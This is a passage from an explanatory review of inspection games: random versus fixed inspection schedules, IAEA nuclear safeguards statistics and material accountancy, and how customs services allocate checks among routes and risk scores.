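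Suppose r + λ is 1 per year and q is 0.5. With visits at fixed intervals, the firm's incentive to comply is weakest just after a visit, so the interval can be at most 8.3 months. Later in the interval, the incentive is stronger than it needs to be. If the chance of a visit is the same every day, the incentive never varies, and one visit a year on average is enough, about 30 per cent fewer than with fixed intervals.

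But a random visit may tell the regulator little, because it may come a week after the previous one, when the regulator already knows the firm's quality. This matters if the regulator uses the results, for example to help parents choose between schools. Varas and colleagues prove that the best schedule may then begin with a "holiday" with no visits. When the holiday ends, the regulator visits some firms at once and the others at random, at a constant rate. Each of the following schedules gives the firm in the example just enough incentive.

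| Length of holiday | Share of firms visited when it ends | Average time between visits |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12 months |
| 3 months | 28% | 11.6 months |
| 6 months | 65% | 10.2 months |
| 8.3 months | 100% | 8.3 months |

The first schedule is completely random and the last is periodic. A regulator that cares only about incentives should choose the first, and one that cares mainly about information should inspect periodically. A three-month break after each visit requires few extra inspections, since it shortens the average gap between visits by less than two weeks. To run a schedule with such a break, a regulator needs only two lists, one of recently visited firms and one of all others.

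Varas and colleagues note that both kinds of schedule are used in practice. American aviation rules require certain aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours, because finding a hazard is valuable in itself. Restaurant hygiene inspections are typically random.

### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

Ball and Knoepfle show that fixed dates can also be best for an inspector who has no other use for the information, when the project may end before the next inspection.

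In their model, the inspectee either works or shirks at each moment. Breakthroughs, such as inventions, arrive at rate λG while the inspectee works, and breakdowns, such as a bank's default, arrive at rate λB while it shirks. Either event is public and ends the project, along with the inspectee's income from it. In the simplest version, an inspection reveals any earlier shirking, and the inspector then ends the project. There is no fine, so the inspectee loses only its future income. The inspector pays the same for every inspection and looks for the cheapest schedule that keeps the inspectee working.

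Suppose an entrepreneur draws an income of 1 a year from an investor, whether working or not, and discounts the future at 10 per cent a year. Work brings a breakthrough, which ends the project, at a rate of 0.9 per year, and there are no breakdowns. Working throughout is then worth 1/(0.9 + 0.1) = 1 to the entrepreneur. Shirking forever without inspections is worth 1/0.1 = 10, because the project never ends.

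An inspection after t years takes 10 away from a shirker, a loss worth 10 × exp(−0.1t) at the start. To deter shirking, this discounted loss must average at least 9, the difference between 10 and 1. The inspector's expected cost falls much faster with delay, as exp(−t), because an honest entrepreneur will probably finish before a late inspection is due, and then the inspection never takes place.

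Suppose the inspector tosses a coin to decide whether the first visit comes after six months or two years. Compared with a visit fixed at the average date, fifteen months, the coin toss raises the shirker's expected loss by 0.3 per cent and the inspector's expected cost by 29 per cent. For the same expected cost as the coin toss, the inspector could announce a first visit after just under a year. That would raise the shirker's expected loss from 8.85, which is too little to deter shirking, to 9.06, which is enough.

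The shirker's loss and the inspector's cost both fall steeply with delay at first and then level off, so randomness raises both on average. The better schedule depends on which curve bends more. Ball and Knoepfle describe the bend in the shirker's curve as the inspectee's attitude to risk over the time of punishment, and it depends on the inspectee's own effort. A shirking entrepreneur expects the project to last, so a punishment next year hurts almost as much as one today, and the curve is nearly straight.

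The best schedule in this example is a visit every 12.6 months. Random visits at a constant rate would have to come every 13.3 months on average. Although the random visits are slightly further apart, an honest entrepreneur receives one on average before the breakthrough, compared with 0.63 under the fixed schedule. The fixed schedule leads to fewer visits because 61 per cent of honest entrepreneurs reach the breakthrough before the first fixed date.

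The comparison is reversed for a bank manager. Suppose the manager gains 1 a year from prudence and 8 from reckless lending, which leads to default at a rate of 0.3 per year. There are no breakthroughs, and the discount rate is again 10 per cent. Prudence is worth 1/0.1 = 10, and recklessness without inspections is worth 8/(0.1 + 0.3) = 20. A reckless manager may well lose the bank before a late inspection, so the threat of one does little to deter recklessness. The same coin toss now raises the reckless manager's expected loss by 4.5 per cent and the inspector's cost by only 0.3 per cent.

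The best schedule keeps the chance of a visit constant over time, because the manager can switch between prudence and recklessness. If the manager had to choose one permanently, the inspector would do best to mix very early visits with very late ones. But a manager who can switch would become reckless once the early period had passed without a visit, knowing that the next one was far off. With a constant chance, one visit every 30 months on average is enough, whereas fixed dates require one every 21 months.

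When λG and λB are equal, random and predictable schedules cost the same, so randomness has no advantage of its own if an inspection uncovers all earlier shirking. If the two parties discount the future differently, their respective discount rates have to be added to λG and λB before comparing them. This favors random visits when the inspectee is more impatient than the inspector.

The same reasoning explains why random visits have an advantage in the model of Varas and colleagues. As an inspection moves further into the future, its effect on the firm's incentive shrinks at the rate r + λ, because today's effort may no longer show by then, while its cost to the regulator shrinks only at the rate r. Randomness therefore adds more to the incentive than to the cost.

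### Cramming and missed evidence

So far, we have assumed that evidence of shirking is permanent. Ball and Knoepfle also consider an inspectee who can remove the evidence by going back to work, as a student does by cramming before an exam. If the inspectee can do this quickly enough compared with the rate at which shirking leaves traces, visits at a constant random rate are best even where work mainly brings breakthroughs. The case for visiting the entrepreneur on fixed dates therefore depends on the investor being able to detect a year of idleness even after a week of work.

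Inspections that can miss evidence strengthen the case for fixed intervals. An inspectee that has just passed an inspection will probably pass another one a week later, so the closely spaced visits that a random schedule sometimes produces are wasteful. Fixed intervals are still best where the inspectee's effort mainly produces breakthroughs, and if inspections are unreliable enough, they are also best where effort mainly prevents breakdowns.

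When inspections are fairly reliable, the best schedule for preventing breakdowns again includes a holiday, a period after each visit with no inspections, even though this inspector doesn't value information for its own sake. Suppose the bank manager's reckless lending takes six months on average to leave a trace. The inspector should then stay away for a year after each visit and come at the end of that year with probability 0.47. Otherwise, the inspector should come at a random time after that, with the same chance of a visit at every moment and an average further wait of 20 months.

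All these models fix what the inspectee earns. In *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, Wong (2022) lets the principal design the contract as well as the monitoring, using dismissal but not payments as an incentive. Random monitoring is also best in this setting. If the contract must rule out shirking altogether, checks become rarer and more informative as long as they find nothing wrong.

### When inspectees half expect a surprise visit

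The timing of many official inspections falls between periodic and fully random. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) plots the timing of nine American inspection programmes, including those for restaurants, mines, public housing and drug manufacturers. In all nine, anyone who knows the date of the last visit can make a good guess at whether the next one is near.

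Gandhi and colleagues studied nursing homes, which by law must have an unannounced inspection at least every 15 months. About three-quarters of inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. To measure effort, they used daily payroll records from 2017 to 2019 and combined total hours of care per resident, nurses' hours, weekend staffing and similar figures into one index. The index also reflects how rarely a home uses physical restraints and antipsychotic drugs. They took deaths between 2013 and 2019 from the records of Medicare, the public health insurance programme that covers almost all the residents. They compared each home with itself at different points between inspections, adjusting for the calendar week and the patients' health on admission.

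Effort jumps in the week of the inspection. It stays somewhat raised for about 20 weeks, while inspectors may return to check whether the home has corrected its faults. It then drops and stays low until about week 35, when the next inspection starts to become likely and effort rises again. Patient survival follows the same pattern.

Outside the inspection week, effort varies by only about 0.15 standard deviations over the cycle. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that a full standard deviation of extra effort lowers mortality by 5.4 per cent, so deaths differ by less than 1 per cent between the best and worst weeks. A change in the mix of patients does not seem to explain this difference, because the survival predicted from patients' condition before admission hardly changes over the cycle. Homes in states with shorter cycles also increase their effort sooner, as one would expect if they are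 responding to the risk of inspection.

Effort rises with that risk, but each further increase in risk adds less effort. A steady, moderate risk should therefore produce more effort on average than many weeks of almost no risk followed by a few weeks of high risk. Gandhi and colleagues fitted a model of the homes' decisions to estimate how much more. The table shows the model's results for three ways of timing the same number of inspections, each compared with no inspections.

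| Timing | Lives saved per year | Reduction in the regulator's uncertainty about quality |
|---|---|---|
| Current pattern | 886 | 56.3% |
| Same chance every week | 978 | 54.8% |
| Known date | 771 | 56.3% |

Making the visits unpredictable would save 92 more lives a year, about as many as increasing inspections by 10 per cent. Gandhi and colleagues (2025) put the equivalent increase at 12 per cent in an earlier version of the study. The regulator would lose little information, because the part of a home's quality that varies changes so quickly that an inspection result is a poor guide to it by the middle of the cycle. Keeping information fresh is therefore a weak reason for fixed dates here. Unpredictability also makes extra inspections somewhat more useful. Increasing inspections by a quarter would save another 226 lives with the current timing and 247 with random timing.

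These are predictions from a model, since none of the homes in the data faced a constant risk of inspection. The law would also have to change, because it limits gaps to 15 months, and about 29 per cent of gaps would exceed that if the chance of inspection were the same every week and the average gap were 53 weeks. If the regulator kept both the limit and the number of inspections, it could hold the risk constant only until the deadline. About two-thirds of the visits would then fall in the final week, so much of the predictability comes from the limit.

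Inspectees can also react to a few hours' warning. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, studied hotels, food courts and other places in Los Angeles County where several food businesses share an address. When an inspector checks several of them on the same day, all but the first may know the inspector is coming. Makofske used 9,545 inspections of 1,913 businesses to compare each business's results on these shared days with its results on days when it was the only one inspected at its address. Inspectors found 7.75 per cent more violations, and 16.3 per cent more of the most serious kind, when the business was inspected alone. The full effect of a warning is probably larger, because the shared-day results include the first business inspected, which had no warning. The comparison measures only the effect of what a kitchen can fix while the inspector finishes next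 door.

More frequent visits can help people evade inspection if the timing is regular. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation (2018)* reports on efforts to stop market vendors from selling hake, using visits that were frequent or infrequent and predictable or unpredictable. Vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often under frequent, predictable visits as under any other combination. Frequent visits gave them more chances to learn the schedule.

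### Choosing a schedule

The models and the evidence point to five conditions that an inspector can check before choosing.

| | Favours fixed dates | Favours random visits |
|---|---|---|
| Effort just before a visit | Cannot hide earlier neglect | Can hide it |
| Effect of shirking on the project | Makes it last longer | Makes it end sooner |
| Reliability of inspections | Low | High |
| Main purpose of inspections | Up-to-date information | Incentives |
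| Resources | Too few to deter everywhere | Enough to deter everywhere |

The conditions can conflict, but the first often determines which schedule is better. In the model of Gandhi and colleagues, three-quarters of the effort that affects an inspection's result comes from the week of the inspection, so a nursing home that knows the date can neglect its residents for most of the year and still do well. A researcher on a long grant can't rely on last-minute effort if the reviewer can tell a year's work from a week's. Idleness also keeps the grant running, so a review on a fixed date is better.

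The inspector's reliability also matters, since a missed date is easier to notice than a skipped random visit. Varas and colleagues suggest that an inspector with many inspectees can make skipped visits easier to notice by committing to visit a fixed share of them in every period. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, find that periodic inspections achieve the most compliance when the inspectee is also supposed to report its own violations, with inspections suspended while it admits to one. An inspector with a single inspectee can't commit to visiting a fixed share, so it may do better with a timetable it will keep than with random visits it is tempted to skip.

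## How do nuclear safeguards allow for measurements that err?

In most of the models so far, an inspector who arrives in time finds the violation and never accuses anyone wrongly. Nuclear inspectors can err in both ways, because they weigh material, measure its radiation or send samples to a laboratory, and each result is slightly off. They may miss a theft smaller than their measurement error, or find a shortfall at a plant where nobody has taken anything.

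The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out these inspections. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty agree to put all their nuclear material under the agency's safeguards. According to the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, the agency looks for diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared plants, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the country. Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use, for weapons or unknown purposes. The models in this section deal with diversion and treat the state and the plant operator as a single inspectee.

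For each material, the agency defines a significant quantity, which is the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. It also estimates a conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts if it had already built and tested the necessary plants.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
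| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Unirradiated compounds of either | as for the metal | 1–3 weeks |
| Either one in irradiated fuel | as for the metal | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a time that depends on the conversion time. Avenhaus and Krieger (2010), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, give detection times of 7 to 10 days for plutonium and highly enriched uranium and three months for spent reactor fuel. Inspectors therefore visited German stores of spent fuel every three months.

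These intervals come from criteria the agency wrote for each type of plant between 1988 and 1995. The agency now plans state by state, and may set a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. Its planners list the technically plausible routes to a bomb without judging whether the state intends to follow any of them.

### Fixing the rate of false alarms

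An inspector with imperfect measurements may raise a false alarm against an inspectee that has complied, or miss a violation by one that has diverted material. Statisticians write α for the probability of a false alarm and β for the probability of a missed violation. If the inspector raises the alarm at a smaller shortfall of material, β falls but α rises.

An inspectee who knows the test can decide how much material to take, where to take it from and how to hide it. Avenhaus and colleagues therefore treat inspection as a hypothesis test against someone who can manipulate the data.

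The problem becomes simpler if the inspector first fixes α, the probability of a false alarm. A compliant inspectee's expected payoff is then fixed too, and a violator's depends only on β, the probability that a diversion goes undetected. The violator wants β as high as possible and the inspector wants it as low as possible, whatever either stands to gain or lose, so they play a zero-sum game over β. The inspector chooses the test that does best against the diversion that is hardest to detect.

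Choosing α does require knowing the stakes. Suppose an alarm costs the inspectee f whether or not it has done anything wrong. If d = 1 − β is the probability of detection, violating is worth (1 − d)g − df and complying is worth −αf. The inspectee complies if

d ≥ (g + αf)/(g + f).

In the running example, where g = 10 and f = 40, the required detection probability is 0.2 without false alarms, 0.208 if the false-alarm probability α is 1 per cent, and 0.36 if α is 20 per cent. It rises with α because an inspectee that may be punished even when it complies has less reason to comply.

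Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, look for simple rules for setting such tests when inspections take place over time. They assume that the inspector announces its procedure in advance and find that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspectee then complies.

The agency sets α, the probability of a false alarm, before it runs its tests, typically at 1 per cent. It says it keeps α low to limit the number of discrepancies it has to investigate, so the choice reflects its workload rather than what the inspectee stands to gain or lose. Even at this rate, an agency that ran 100 independent tests a year on honest plants would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

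### Checking the operator's figures

Plant operators measure their own material and report the results, and inspectors check a sample. In this task, called data verification, a store holds N containers, and r of them contain less than the operator's falsified records state. The inspector measures n containers chosen at random. If the measurements are perfect, the inspector misses the theft only when the sample includes none of those r containers.

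Any one container is outside the sample with probability 1 − n/N. If the r containers were independent of each other, all of them would be outside it with probability (1 − n/N)ʳ. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives

n = N(1 − β^(1/r)).

If 5 of 100 containers are falsified and the inspector accepts a 10 per cent chance of missing the theft, n is 100 × (1 − 0.631) = 36.9, where 0.631 is the fifth root of 0.1. The inspector therefore has to measure 37 containers.

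The containers are not quite independent. With 37 in the sample and 63 outside it, the first falsified container is outside with probability 63/100. If it is, the second is outside with probability 62/99, and so on. Multiplying the five fractions gives a probability of 0.093 that the sample misses all five falsified containers. With 36 containers in the sample, that probability would be 0.101, so 37 is also the exact answer here.

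The agency uses this formula with three standard detection probabilities, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. In the example, these require checking 5, 13 and 37 containers. Raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 almost triples the work.

The inspector doesn't know r, but it can work out the smallest r that would be useful to the operator. Suppose each container holds 1.6 kg of plutonium. The operator has to empty at least five to get a significant quantity, which is 8 kg. Stealing from more containers would only make the inspector more likely to sample one of them, so if measurements are perfect, the operator empties exactly five. The agency's formula uses this minimum for r.

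Imperfect instruments affect how much an operator would take from each container. Suppose the inspector has a quick radiation check that detects a theft only if at least half of a container's contents are gone. The operator can take slightly less than half from each of 11 containers, and the check will not detect the theft even if the inspector uses it on all 100.

To counter this, the inspector must measure part of the sample more precisely. With r = 11 the formula gives 19 containers. If the inspector measures 19 precisely and another 18 quickly, the chance of missing 8 kg is below 10 per cent for either kind of theft. The operator could also take 5 per cent from every container. Only a very accurate measurement can reveal this, but a few such measurements may be enough. The agency calls these cases gross, partial and bias defects. Its "nested" sampling plans divide a sample among two or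 three methods so that inspectors make as few of the most precise measurements as possible.

At a store for spent fuel, the inspector has to prepare for a diversion from just one cask (r = 1). Avenhaus and Krieger describe a store at the Emsland nuclear power plant in Lingen, Germany, with room for 125 loaded casks. Each cask holds 19 fuel elements with about 5 kg of plutonium apiece, so a single cask contains far more than a significant quantity. When r = 1, the chance of detection is n/N, the share of casks that the inspector checks.

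Inspectors cannot measure the fuel once it is in the casks, so they check the seals. Each seal takes about five minutes to check, and a one-day visit may leave only two or three hours for this. In that time, inspectors can check 24 to 36 seals, which in a full store gives a detection probability of 19 to 29 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, they would have to check 113 seals and spend more than nine hours among hot, radioactive casks.

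If inspectors detect an opened cask with probability 0.25 at each quarterly visit, and with certainty at the annual inventory, a violation that starts just after the inventory goes undetected for 8.2 months on average, compared with three months if every check were perfect. The inspectors have to sample from all the casks each time, even though they will check some twice. If they skipped casks they had already checked, the operator could open one of those and go undetected until the inventory.

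### Balancing the books

Inspectors can count sealed containers, but not the powder, liquid and gas in a plant that makes or reprocesses fuel. At such a plant they rely on material accountancy, which resembles a shop's annual stocktaking. The operator takes a physical inventory, usually once a year, and compares it with the books. The difference is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory.

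A plant that begins the year with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 790 kg should have 60 kg left. If it finds only 52 kg, its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 8 kg.

If all the material comes in countable items, any MUF other than zero indicates a problem. In a bulk plant, MUF is rarely zero because every term in the balance has a measurement error. The inspector therefore needs to know σ, the standard deviation of MUF when nothing is missing. At a plant that reprocesses plutonium, the agency expects σ to be about 1 per cent of the material in the balance. For a plant handling 800 kg a year, that is 8 kg, or one significant quantity.

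If errors are normally distributed and the inspector accepts a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, it should raise the alarm when MUF exceeds 2.33σ, or 18.6 kg. A theft of 8 kg then has only a 9 per cent chance of setting off the alarm. At a plant ten times as large, the same theft would have a 1.3 per cent chance, barely above the false alarm rate.

At the smaller plant, raising the false alarm rate from 1 to 5 per cent raises the chance of detection from 9 to 26 per cent. With the stakes of the running example, the inspectee would violate at the lower rate and comply at the higher one. The lowest false alarm rate that deters it is about 4.2 per cent, at which an honest plant would face a false alarm about once in 24 years instead of once in 100. The stakes are invented, but the example shows that an alarm threshold set to avoid false alarms can fail to deter violations.

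An operator that steals material from such a plant can hide the loss in two ways. It can keep honest records and hope that the missing amount will pass for measurement error, which the agency calls diversion into MUF. Or it can leave the stolen material in the records, which the agency calls diversion into D, after the statistic that totals the differences between the operator's measurements and the inspector's. In that case the theft doesn't affect MUF, and inspectors can discover it only by measuring the containers themselves.

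An operator can combine the two methods. The agency can then recalculate the balance using its own measurements instead of the operator's. On average, the recalculated balance equals the whole stolen amount, however the operator has split the theft between the methods. But inspectors measure only samples and must use the operator's figures for the rest. An operator may also write off stolen material as waste, so inspectors have to check the write-offs too.

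### One balance or twelve

A plant could close its balance every month instead of once a year. The next table compares the two methods for the plant with a σ of 8 kg, assuming that the monthly errors are independent and equally large. Both methods have a total false alarm rate of 1 per cent a year.

| Test | Detection if 8 kg disappears in one month | Detection if 8 kg disappears evenly over the year |
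|---|---|---|
| Each month's MUF separately | 63% | 3% |
| The year's MUF only | 9% | 9% |

Monthly tests are much better than an annual balance at catching a sudden theft. But an operator who knows the inspector is using them will steal a little each month and hardly ever be caught. When the operator chooses the pattern of theft after learning which test is used, the annual balance has a 9 per cent chance of detecting it, compared with 3 per cent for the monthly tests.

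No other test can guarantee a higher chance of detection than the annual balance. If the inspector knew how much the operator would steal each month, its best test would be a weighted sum of the monthly figures, with each month's weight equal to the amount stolen divided by the variance of that month's error. If the operator steals in proportion to these variances, all the weights are equal, so the best test is the plain sum of the monthly figures, which is the year's MUF. The operator cannot improve on this pattern either, because the annual test's chance of detecting the theft depends only on the total stolen. The two strategies therefore form an equilibrium.

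The result also holds when the monthly errors are correlated. They usually are, because the inventory that closes one month opens the next. These intermediate inventories cancel out in the annual sum, so taking them, or measuring them more accurately, does not improve detection of the worst pattern of theft.

All this assumes that the total theft and the yearly false alarm rate are fixed, and that detecting a theft in December is as good as detecting it in January. The last assumption is false for plutonium. Someone who stole 8 kg of a plutonium compound in January could have the metal parts of a bomb by February, but the annual balance would not raise an alarm until the end of the year.

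The agency therefore tries to detect both the loss of a significant quantity at a plant over the whole balance period and an abrupt loss, which inspectors look for in interim inventory checks. Running both tests weakens each one less than one might expect. If the inspector in the example split the permitted false alarms equally between them, the sudden theft would be caught at least 55 per cent of the time and the gradual one nearly 6 per cent of the time.

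### Arriving at random

The standard safeguards agreement allows the agency to make some of its routine inspections without notice, "in accordance with the principle of random sampling". The agency also makes random inspections at short notice, mainly at plants that make reactor fuel. Operators there declare their receipts, production and shipments in a "mailbox" almost as they happen, before they know whether an inspector will come. Inspectors then compare what is in the plant with these declarations.

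Kumakura's *Modification of Short Notice Random Inspection approach for LEU fuel handling facility* describes how random inspections work in Japan. Planners decide how many visits to make and when, using a list of possible inspection dates and the time that each item stays at the plant. If every item stays long enough for an inspector to find it there, a few visits give all the material that passes through the plant a chance of being inspected. Random visits also make it harder for plants to lend each other material so that inspectors count it twice.

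The agency has a similar arrangement at centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium. Its inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice to check that the operator is not enriching uranium beyond the declared level.

Theorists have studied unannounced inspections for the agency's purposes since at least Canty and Avenhaus (2001), who presented *Unannounced inspection for integrated safeguards* at a symposium in Vienna. Their models of detection time only partly support random dates, because the inspector has no reason to randomise if the operator can see the visits. The agency has another reason to keep dates unpredictable, which is that borrowing material or tidying records hides cheating only briefly, so the operator must know when the inspectors will come.

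Avenhaus and Krieger (2010) solve four models of unannounced inspections, all of which assume no false alarms. They argue that false alarms have little effect on the best inspection dates, and that at a store an inspector can resolve one on the spot. But at a fuel plant, an inspector can conclude little from an anomaly during the year until the operator closes the material balance.

The models can therefore help the agency decide when to inspect, but not how often, because that depends on the state's payoffs, which practitioners had never estimated. Avenhaus and Krieger report that the IAEA and Euratom, the European Union's safeguards authority, instead adopted "a pragmatic solution".

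The IAEA and Euratom had jointly carried out an annual inventory check and three further inspections a year at German stores of spent fuel. In 2010 the IAEA proposed keeping the inventory check and replacing the other three inspections with one random inspection, with a selection probability of 20 per cent and 24 hours' notice. If this means that each store has a one-in-five chance of a visit each year, and inspectors check a quarter of the seals, the random inspection would have a 5 per cent chance each year of finding a single opened cask. Most of the deterrence must then come from the annual inventory check, the surveillance cameras and a further visit that Euratom planned to make on its own.

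The proposal was part of a wider move to "integrated safeguards", under which the agency can inspect some plants less once it has concluded that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. Hiroshima for Peace counts 69 states without nuclear weapons under integrated safeguards at the end of 2021.

### What states allow and pay for

IAEA inspectors work under agreements with the states they inspect, so they can't go wherever and whenever their budget allows, as an inspector in a model can. For routine inspections, the agency normally gives at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5 per cent, and a week elsewhere. It may carry out only a portion of these inspections unannounced.

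Inspectors on routine visits may go only to agreed points in a plant. If the agency wants to see more, it needs the state's agreement. The state must also accept each inspector by name. For reactors and sealed stores, the standard agreement limits routine inspection to 50 person-days a year, and the smallest facilities may receive at most one routine inspection a year.

Advance notice is hard to model because its effect depends on what an operator can hide before the inspector arrives. Avenhaus and Krieger treat short-notice inspections as if they were unannounced. This is reasonable for storage sites where cameras record what happens between the notice and the inspector's arrival. At a fuel plant, a day's notice could make a considerable difference, because the operator could use it to move powder and alter records.

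A state can also withdraw its consent altogether. In July 2025, after Israeli and American air strikes on its nuclear sites, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and its inspectors left the country. In the standard models, the inspectee cannot do this. Refusing inspectors prevents the agency from finding out what has happened to the material, but it is conspicuous, so it alerts other states.

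Access also differs between states. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency's conclusions for that year covered only selected facilities in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, and only the particular items under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan.

Funding is a longer-standing problem. Between 1984 and 2004, the amount of separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium under inspection grew more than sixfold, while the safeguards budget barely doubled, according to teaching slides from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025). The slides, updated in October 2025, list this among worrying trends that continue. In an undated leaflet, the IAEA also says that funding has not kept pace with demand.

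### How much of the theory the agency uses

The agency has taken some interest in game theory, and its tight budget gives it good reason to. *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections* (Krieger and Avenhaus, 2018), presented at an IAEA conference, describes two inspection games, one with a fixed number of visits and one that fixes only the expected number. Three IAEA staff members contributed to *Random Inspection Planning For Misuse Detection In Safeguards* (Krieger, Bevill and colleagues, 2021), which describes the agency as interested in statistical models for planning random inspections. Germany paid for the 2020 book by Avenhaus and Krieger through its programme of support for IAEA safeguards.

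Interest in the theory does not show that the agency adopted it, but the agency's practice matches the theory closely in two respects. Its sampling formula assumes an opponent who falsifies as few items as possible, and its nested plans are designed for one who exploits an instrument's weakness. The agency also combines an annual balance with interim checks, which is a sensible compromise between two models with different aims.

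The theory has had less visible influence on how the agency divides its effort. Ward and Schneider (2016), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization*, combine an inspection game with simulated violations at a centrifuge plant to find the best set of safeguards for a limited budget. They call this application novel more than fifty years after Dresher's paper, which suggests that such calculations were not routine.

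The largest gap concerns deterrence. In an inspection game, the deterrence threshold determines how much inspection is enough. According to the agency's glossary, better detection should deter more, but the level of deterrence is "essentially non-quantifiable". This is probably right, since nobody can say with confidence what a bomb is worth to a government. The agency can calculate that checking 13 containers gives an even chance of detection and checking 37 gives a 90 per cent chance, but it has no formula for deciding which of the two is needed to deter a particular state.

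## How do customs services and auditors choose what to check?

A customs service or a tax office receives far more containers or tax returns than it can examine, and a cheat can gain much more from some than from others. The inspector knows something about each one, such as where a container comes from or how much income a taxpayer declares. It must divide its checks among them, knowing that an inspectee who expects a check in one place can cheat in another.

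### Dividing inspections among unequal targets

Suppose three routes lead into a port. Each brings one container a day, and customs can open 20 containers every hundred days. A smuggler will hide one illegal load in one of the containers. A load that gets through is worth 10 on route A, 6 on route B and 2 on route C. The fine is four times the value of the load, as in the running example. If customs opens a container with probability x, the smuggler's expected gain is 10 − 50x on route A, 6 − 30x on route B and 2 − 10x on route C.

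| Inspections per hundred days on A, B and C | Gain on A | Gain on B | Gain on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 0, 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 6.7, 6.7, 6.7 | 6.7 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 12.5, 7.5, 0 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 2 |

If customs inspects only the most valuable route, the smuggler moves to route B and gains 6. An even split is no better, because it uses a third of the inspections on route C, which no smuggler would choose. The last division makes routes A and B equally attractive to the smuggler, so moving an inspection from one to the other would raise the smuggler's gain on the route that lost it. Customs can ignore route C because a load there is worth at most 2.

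Deutsch, Golany and colleagues (2013), in *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds*, give the general rule. Let aᵢ be the gain from an undetected violation at site i, and bᵢ that gain plus the penalty. In equilibrium, the inspector reduces the inspectee's expected gain to the same level δ at every site it inspects, by inspecting site i with probability

xᵢ = (aᵢ − δ)/bᵢ.

The level δ makes these probabilities add up to the inspector's capacity. Sites where aᵢ is below δ get no inspections. In the example, customs inspects only route A if it can make fewer than 8 inspections per hundred days. Above 8 it adds route B, and above about 29 it adds route C. It needs 60 to make smuggling unprofitable everywhere.

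Deutsch and colleagues also allow for limits at individual sites. Suppose the equipment on route A can handle only 10 inspections per hundred days. The smuggler can then always gain 5 there, so customs has no reason to reduce the gain on route B below 5. Reducing it to 5 takes about 3 inspections, and customs has no use for the remaining 7 inspections until it buys more equipment for route A.

More capacity can even make the inspector worse off. Suppose customs loses 25 when it misses a load on route A, 45 when it misses one on route B, and 5 when it catches a load on either. With 7 inspections per hundred days, the smuggler always uses route A, and customs loses 23.6 on average. With 20 inspections, the average loss rises to 29 because the extra checks on route A lead the smuggler to use route B a third of the time, where smuggling does more harm.

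This happens only if customs cannot commit. If customs announces 12.5 inspections on route A and 7.5 on route B, and then shifts a tiny fraction from A to B, the smuggler chooses A every time. Customs then loses about 22.5, less than it lost with 7 inspections.

The division of effort also depends on how much extra effort improves detection. *Multi-agent interaction and nonlinear Markov games* (2019) summarises a model by Avenhaus and Kilgour in which an inspector divides its effort between two inspectees, and the chance of detection need not rise in proportion to effort. If the first hour at a site reveals most of what there is to find, spreading the effort makes sense. If a search is useless until it is nearly complete, the inspector may do better to pick one site at random and search it thoroughly.

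### Why risk scores need random checks

Customs services usually know more about a container than its route. American customs uses targeting software to give each container a risk score, and selects some containers for closer inspection based on these scores. If it simply opens the containers with the highest scores, a smuggler can respond by trying to lower the score of his own.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 consignments come from unfamiliar shippers and the rest from established ones. A smuggler gains 10 from a load that gets through and loses 40 if customs finds it. The smuggler would normally use an unfamiliar shipper, but can pay 8 to hide the load in an established firm's cargo instead. If customs opens only unfamiliar shippers' containers, hiding the load this way brings a safe profit of 2, even if customs opens all 100.

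To deter both methods, customs has to open 20 per cent of the containers from unfamiliar shippers and 4 per cent of those from established ones. That takes 56 inspections, compared with 200 if customs had no risk scores and opened 20 per cent of all containers. The scores save more inspections when they are more expensive to fake. If the disguise cost only 2, customs would have to open 16 per cent of the established firms' containers, and the total would rise to 164. If it cost more than 10, customs would not have to open any of them.

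Keeping the scoring rules secret helps only to a degree, because a smuggler can send harmless consignments and see which ones customs opens. Random checks also help customs find mistakes in the scoring. If customs never opens low-scoring containers, it will never find anything in them, and its records will seem to confirm that they are safe.

US Customs and Border Protection also tries to make low-risk status harder to fake. Bakshi and Gans (2009) study its Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism, which rewards firms for improving security earlier in the supply chain and so reduces the need for inspections at American ports. They model it as a game between the agency, the trading firms and terrorists. In the example above, better security at a firm's warehouse makes it harder to hide a load in its cargo. But this works only if the firm has actually improved its security, so the agency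 has to check that too.

Customs services have good reason to limit physical inspections. According to an undated article from Marine Link, a shipping news site, physically inspecting one container may occupy two inspectors for a full day, and before September 2001 the share of American imports inspected this way had fallen as low as 2 per cent. If the checks had been purely random and always found the contraband, that rate would have deterred only smugglers whose penalty was at least 49 times their gain. According to the article, this level of inspection worked adequately when the main risk was firms under-reporting their imports.

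### Patrol boats and cargoes of different sizes

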